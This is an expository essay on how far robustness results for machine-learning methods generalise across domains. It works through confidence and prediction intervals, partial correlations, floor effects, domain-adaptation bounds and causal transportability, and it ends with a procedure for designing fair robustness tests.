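Suppose a training method improves robustness in all five domains where researchers try it. If it worked in a share p of all domains, and they had drawn the five at random, the chance of five successes would be p⁵. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

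$$p^5=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.05^{1/5}\approx 0.55$$

If a method succeeds in five out of five domains, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate across domains is about 55%, so it might still fail in almost half of all domains. With four successes out of five, the lower bound falls to about 34%. A lower bound of 90% would require 29 successes in a row.

Even the 55% figure depends on drawing the domains at random, which researchers almost never do. They choose domains with public datasets or simulators that are easy to run, often ones where they expect the method to work, and they are less likely to publish failures. If this selection favours successes, the true share could be well below 55%.

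*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) distinguishes between the fixed and random factors of an experiment. In one example, three language models have to find a checkmating move on a chessboard. The board position is a random factor because the researcher draws it from a pool. The number of worked examples in the prompt is a fixed factor. The results can generalise to other positions from the pool, but not to other numbers of worked examples.

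Most robustness studies keep the task the same and, at best, treat their datasets as a random sample of the possible datasets for that task. Testing classifiers on 20 more sets of photographs therefore makes conclusions about photographs more certain, but not conclusions about robot arms.

Matteucci and Neumann define a study's external validity as the probability that two independent replications of the same size would give results within a chosen tolerance of each other. How similarity is measured depends on whether the researcher wants to know if one model keeps its rank, if the same few models come top, or if the whole ranking stays the same. A study can be large enough to answer one of these questions but not another.

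For the question about the top few models, their results imply that the number of datasets needed, n, is at most:

$$n\le\frac{\bar d}{(1-\alpha)\,\delta}$$

Here d̄ is the average dissimilarity between the top groups on two random datasets (0 if they are identical, 1 if they have no model in common), δ is the tolerance on the same scale, and α is the required probability. If the top three models on any two datasets always have two in common, the two groups contain four different models, so the dissimilarity is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, 100 datasets are enough. The formula is conservative, so fewer may be enough. Matteucci and Neumann also describe how to estimate the number from a small preliminary study and then add experiments until there are enough.

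### The average and the next domain

An engineer usually wants to know what a method will do in one particular domain rather than on average. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) states that an average effect is valid for a particular case only if the effect in that case equals the average.

Suppose a method raises robust accuracy by 10 points on average across five domains, and the gains have a standard deviation of 6 points between domains. To keep the example simple, ignore the measurement error within each domain. The 95% confidence interval for the mean gain is:

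$$10\pm 2.78\times\frac{6}{\sqrt5}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\text{about 3 to 17 points}$$

The whole interval is above zero, so the method probably helps on average. To predict the gain in a new domain, researchers who combine medical trials use a prediction interval, which *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives as:

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

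The symbols are:

- μ̂, the estimated mean gain, here 10;
- τ̂, the standard deviation between domains, here 6;
- SE(μ̂), the standard error of the mean, here 6/√5, or 2.68;
- k, the number of domains;
- t, a multiplier from the t distribution, which is 3.18 for five domains.

The range is 10 ± 3.18 × 6.57, or about −11 to 31 points. So although the five results show a clear average benefit, they are compatible with substantial harm in the sixth domain.

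Studying more domains would narrow the interval for the mean much more than the interval for the next domain. With 30 domains and the same mean and spread, the interval for the mean would shrink to about 8 to 12 points, but the interval for the next domain would still run from about −2 to 22. This remaining width comes from real differences between domains, so an engineer can reduce it only by finding out what causes those differences.

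The interval from −11 to 31 is approximate. It uses k − 2 degrees of freedom, which *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes as an ad hoc way to allow for uncertainty about the spread. Using k − 1 would give about −8 to 28. The formula also assumes that gains follow a normal distribution across domains, which five results are too few to confirm. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, explain that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of the true effects on average over repeated sampling, so a particular interval may cover more or less.

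*Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* applies the formula to prediction model performance and describes the result as a range for a "new but similar study". In robustness research, it is hard to decide which studies count as similar. An interval from five photograph collections may be reasonable for a sixth, but there is no reason to expect it to contain the result for a robot.

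### Ordinary accuracy as a confounder

Two robustness scores can correlate across many models simply because both depend on how good the models are in general. In segmentation, clean performance could account for nearly all of the correlation between robustness to artificial bad weather and robustness to real bad weather. A partial correlation that controls for clean performance removes this shared dependence.

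Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, used this method to test whether language models that do well on one unfamiliar test set also do well on another. They used eight datasets for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), fine-tuning each model on examples from either SNLI or MNLI and testing it on the other seven. They removed the sentence pairs labelled "neutral", which left two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

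The models were four versions of OPT, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and three versions of OLMo2, with 7 to 32 billion. Comparing them with each other would have mixed the effects of size and pretraining with the effect under study. Boglioni and colleagues therefore followed each model through its own fine-tuning and tested it at several checkpoints. For each test set d, they fitted a curve f that predicts the model's score from its in-domain score (its accuracy on the dataset it was learning). They then calculated how far each checkpoint t was above or below the curve:

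$$e^{d}_t=s^{\text{ood}:d}_t-f^{d}\big(s^{\text{ind}}_t\big)$$

If the curve predicts 70% and the model scores 74%, the residual e is 4 points. This resembles effective robustness, except that it compares checkpoints of one model instead of different models. The partial correlation between two test sets is the correlation between their residuals:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2}=\text{corr}\big(\mathbf e^{d_1},\mathbf e^{d_2}\big)$$

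A positive value means that checkpoints that do better than expected on one test set tend to do better than expected on the other.

Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. The partial correlation between the same two test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another. The correlations were not stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made little difference.

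The scores suggest one reason for this. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in percent, for three of the models after training on 128 examples from MNLI.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 13B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-domain) | 89.0 | 61.2 | 87.4 |
| SNLI | 86.8 | 56.7 | 81.8 |
| SciTail | 74.7 | 57.0 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 54.0 | 69.2 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 51.3 | 61.5 |
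| ANLI | 53.0 | 50.9 | 68.3 |
| WNLI | 50.7 | 52.4 | 68.2 |
| PAWS | 48.6 | 54.7 | 66.9 |

OPT 30B did little better than guessing on ANLI, WNLI and PAWS, as did OLMo2 13B on almost every test set. When a model is guessing, its residuals are mostly noise, and the correlation between two sets of noise can be positive or negative by chance, so some of the instability was to be expected. The largest OLMo2 model provides better evidence because it scored well above 50% on every test set except SciTail.

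The two largest models, OPT and OLMo2, also show why a single test set isn't enough. They scored within 2 points of each other on MNLI, but OPT was 21 points ahead on SciTail and OLMo2 was 18 points ahead on PAWS.

Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task and no models much above 30 billion parameters, and that they can't rule out that the models saw the test sets during pretraining. Their method measures whether two scores rise and fall together while one model is learning, but engineers usually need to choose between finished models, which requires knowing whether the scores agree across models. Neighbouring checkpoints also have similar weights, so the checkpoints from one run provide less independent information than their number suggests.

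### Floors, drops and mismatched scales

The near-chance scores in the table are an example of a floor effect, which occurs when a test is so hard that most models score close to the minimum and can't be ranked. The usual attack budget of 8/255 had this effect on the segmentation models in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*. Tests can also be too easy. None of the 21 driving networks that Lechner and colleagues compared crashed in summer, so the summer results couldn't be used to rank them. In both cases, a correlation near zero may only mean that one of the scores hardly varied. Researchers can avoid this by testing several levels of difficulty and using those at which the models' scores differ.

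The choice between absolute and relative drops can reverse a ranking, as these two hypothetical models show:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in fog | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 20% | 2.8 times |
| B | 50% | 36% | 14 points | 28% | 1.3 times |

Model B looks more robust by absolute drop and by increase in errors, while model A looks more robust by relative drop. Yet A gets twice as many foggy images right. Reporting only one of these measures could make either model look more robust, so researchers should publish the raw scores and choose the measure before they see the results.

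Comparisons between tasks also need to allow for guessing. One option is to calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model loses:

$$\text{share lost}=\frac{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{shifted}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose a classifier with two equally common answers falls from 90% to 60% accuracy, and a detector's score falls from 60 to 30. The classifier has lost 33% of its original accuracy, and the detector has lost 50% of its original score. But by guessing, the classifier would get 50% accuracy and the detector a score near zero. Measured by its advantage over guessing, the classifier has lost 75% and the detector still about 50%, so the classifier now has the larger loss.

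The same perturbation budget can also mean different things in different tasks. Under the ℓ₂ norm, its effect depends on image size, because larger images have more values to spread the change across. Spread evenly, a budget of 3 changes each colour value by about 14 steps out of 255 in a 32 × 32 image, but by only about 2 in a 224 × 224 image. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each value regardless of image size, but its effect still depends on the task. Changing every pixel by 8 steps may leave a large dog easy to recognise but hide a distant pedestrian who is only a few pixels wide. The corresponding budget, 8/255, has no natural meaning for a robot's joint angles.

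Severity levels have the same weakness, because level 3 blur removes more detail from a small object than from a large one. For fog, researchers could instead match the distance at which a person can still see an object. If there is no physical quantity to match, they could choose perturbations that make the task equally hard for people. Matching perturbations by how much they harm the models would be circular, because that harm is part of what the test is meant to measure.

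### A bound on the error in a new domain

Learning theory offers a guarantee for a trained classifier that moves to a new domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for any classifier h from a class of possible classifiers H:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(\mathcal D_S,\mathcal D_T)+\lambda$$

The terms are:

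- ε_T(h), the classifier's error rate in the target domain, where an engineer wants to use it;
- ε_S(h), its error rate in the source domain, where its training data came from;
- d, a distance between the inputs in the two domains;
- λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H can achieve on the two domains.

The distance is twice the largest gap, across all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. A pair that disagrees on 10% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs has a gap of 15 points. If that is the largest gap, the source error is 5% and λ is 4%, the bound guarantees a target error of at most 5 + 15 + 4 = 24%.

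The terms correspond to different ways transfer can fail. The distance covers new kinds of input, such as foggy photographs. λ covers conflicts between the domains, such as when the same facts about a person go with a high income in one state and a low income in another. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains, and collecting more source data won't help.

An engineer can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier can separate them easily, the domains are far apart. Estimating λ is harder because it requires labels from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

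In practice, the bound is often too loose to give a useful number. Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. For transfer from books or DVDs to clothing, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss. The full theorem also adds a term for the error in estimating the distance from a limited sample. With about 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain and 1,600 word features, that term is nearly 10, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data for meaningful numbers. The problem is worse for modern neural networks, which can fit far more complex patterns than the linear classifiers they used.

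The theory was more useful for comparing domains. Classifiers trained on more distant kinds of product made more errors on clothing reviews, as the bound suggests, so an engineer could use the distance to choose among sources of training data. But a large distance doesn't prove that a classifier will fail. For example, a classifier may label both foggy and clear photographs correctly even though a network can easily learn to tell them apart.

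The bound also applies only to reusing a trained model. It can't be used to predict whether a training method will work when someone applies it to new data, or which of two models will do better. If one model has a bound of 24% and another a bound of 30%, the second may still make fewer errors.

### Transporting an effect

A claim about a training method is a claim about cause and effect: using the method makes the errors less frequent. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when researchers can carry such an effect from one population to another. In their main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment on people of each age, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can reweight the results:

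$$P^{*}(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^{*}(z)$$

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The term do(x) means that someone assigns the treatment, as in an experiment, instead of observing who takes it. The asterisk marks quantities for New York.

The same formula works for a training method. Suppose the method reduces missed pedestrians by 2 percentage points in daylight and 12 points at night. In test drives that are 20% at night, the average gain is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or 4 points. For a fleet that does 60% of its driving at night, the expected gain is 8 points. Such differences in driving conditions explain part of the variation between domains that makes prediction intervals so wide. But the 8-point estimate is correct only if darkness affects both fleets' cameras in the same way and the fleets don't differ in anything else that changes the gain.

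Researchers can't always tell from data alone whether such assumptions hold. Pearl and Bareinboim change the example so that the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Skill has no effect on the treatment's outcome but tends to rise with age. Suppose New York has a different mix of skill levels. If its people are the same age as in Los Angeles but learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If its people are older, the researchers may have to reweight the result. Both explanations can fit the same data, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ.

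Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram to record how two populations may differ. Arrows show which variables affect which, and an extra marker points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. A researcher who leaves out a marker is claiming that the mechanism is the same in both. The method then determines whether the effect found in the original experiment can be transported to the new population and, if so, gives the formula. If every variable has a marker, researchers have to work out the effect from data on the new population alone.

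One of their examples resembles the use of component scores in driving. Doctors sometimes judge a heart drug by its effect on cholesterol, because cholesterol is quicker to measure than heart disease. Once cholesterol becomes the accepted measure, companies look for ways to lower it directly, which can change how cholesterol levels arise in the population. The old result then needs a correction before anyone applies it to the new population. A detector's miss rate is a similar substitute for collisions. If developers optimise it, they may reduce misses on distant signs that never mattered, and the miss rate may no longer predict collisions as it did before.

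### When the task itself changes

Ben-David and colleagues define their bound for two domains with the same kind of input and the same two possible labels. It applies to a spam filter that moves from one person's email to another's, but not to the step from naming an object to drawing a box around it, because the outputs and the definition of an error are different. It also doesn't apply to a move from photographs to text, because there is no shared set of inputs on which to measure a distance and no single classifier whose combined error could serve as λ.

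Transportability has a similar limit. Pearl and Bareinboim's definition requires both populations to share one causal diagram. They describe how to relax this requirement for some differences in structure, but not for harder cases. A diagram for an image classifier might run from weather to image to label. A diagram for a self-driving car must also include a tracker, a planner, brakes and other drivers, as well as the effect of each steering command on the next image. An experiment on the classifier provides no information about these additional parts, so reweighting its results cannot produce a collision rate.

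An engineer could draw one diagram for the whole car and treat the classifier experiment as evidence about one arrow, the effect of fog on object recognition. The other arrows, such as the effect of missed detections on braking, would need separate experiments. The diagram shows which measurements are missing. Wang and colleagues' stop-sign study covered several of these arrows.

Without those measurements, the argument for transfer between tasks rests on their similarity, though it may still be a good argument. For example, detectors and classifiers often share a backbone, so a defect in the features probably affects both. This justifies running the test on the new task, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

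### Designing a fair test

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* adapts a four-step procedure from psychological testing. Researchers define the conclusion they want to draw from a score, state the conditions under which the score would support it, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. The carmaker, for example, might want to conclude that cars collide less often in real fog when their image classifiers are more accurate in artificial fog.

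Before running the test, the carmaker should write down the property and the predictor, for example collisions per thousand kilometres when visibility is below 100 m, and the classifier's accuracy at one stated level of artificial fog. Otherwise, with 15 corruptions and five severity levels to choose from, some score will probably match the collision rate by luck. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) includes a test of this kind for image classifiers, which fixes a rule for choosing a model using only the original data, then checks whether the chosen model does well on corrupted images.

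A study should include enough models to detect a correlation large enough to be useful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual significance threshold, it needs about 29 independent models, and for a correlation of 0.3 it needs about 85. All of them should be models that an engineer might seriously consider. Training each design several times would show how much of the difference between designs is due to chance.

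The fog in the two tests should match on a property that matters for the task, such as the distance at which objects are still visible, and both tests should include several fog densities. For a claim about attacks, researchers need to adapt the attack to each system.

The researchers should first test how well clean performance explains the results. They can predict each car's collisions in fog from its classifier's accuracy on clear images and its collision rate in clear weather, then check whether adding the fog score makes the prediction more accurate. If it doesn't, the carmaker has no reason to measure the fog score.

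The last check is to test the prediction on domains that weren't used to fit it. The researchers should leave out a whole domain, such as motorways or a different make of vehicle, fit the relationship on the others and predict the results for the missing one. They can repeat this for each domain in turn. A random split of the recordings isn't enough, because the same towns, cameras and road types would appear on both sides. In image classification, Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other shifted datasets was the best predictor of accuracy on a new one, so real results from several domains may predict performance better than an artificial score does.

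Such predictions may well fail. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a study which concluded that the problem of ranking vision methods on unseen domains is "far from being" solved. A fair test therefore needs enough held-out domains to distinguish a real improvement from chance. If the fog score improves the prediction in five out of five independent domains, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. Six out of six would give 0.031. If all six are kinds of road, the carmaker can apply the result to similar roads, but a delivery drone maker would have to run its own test.
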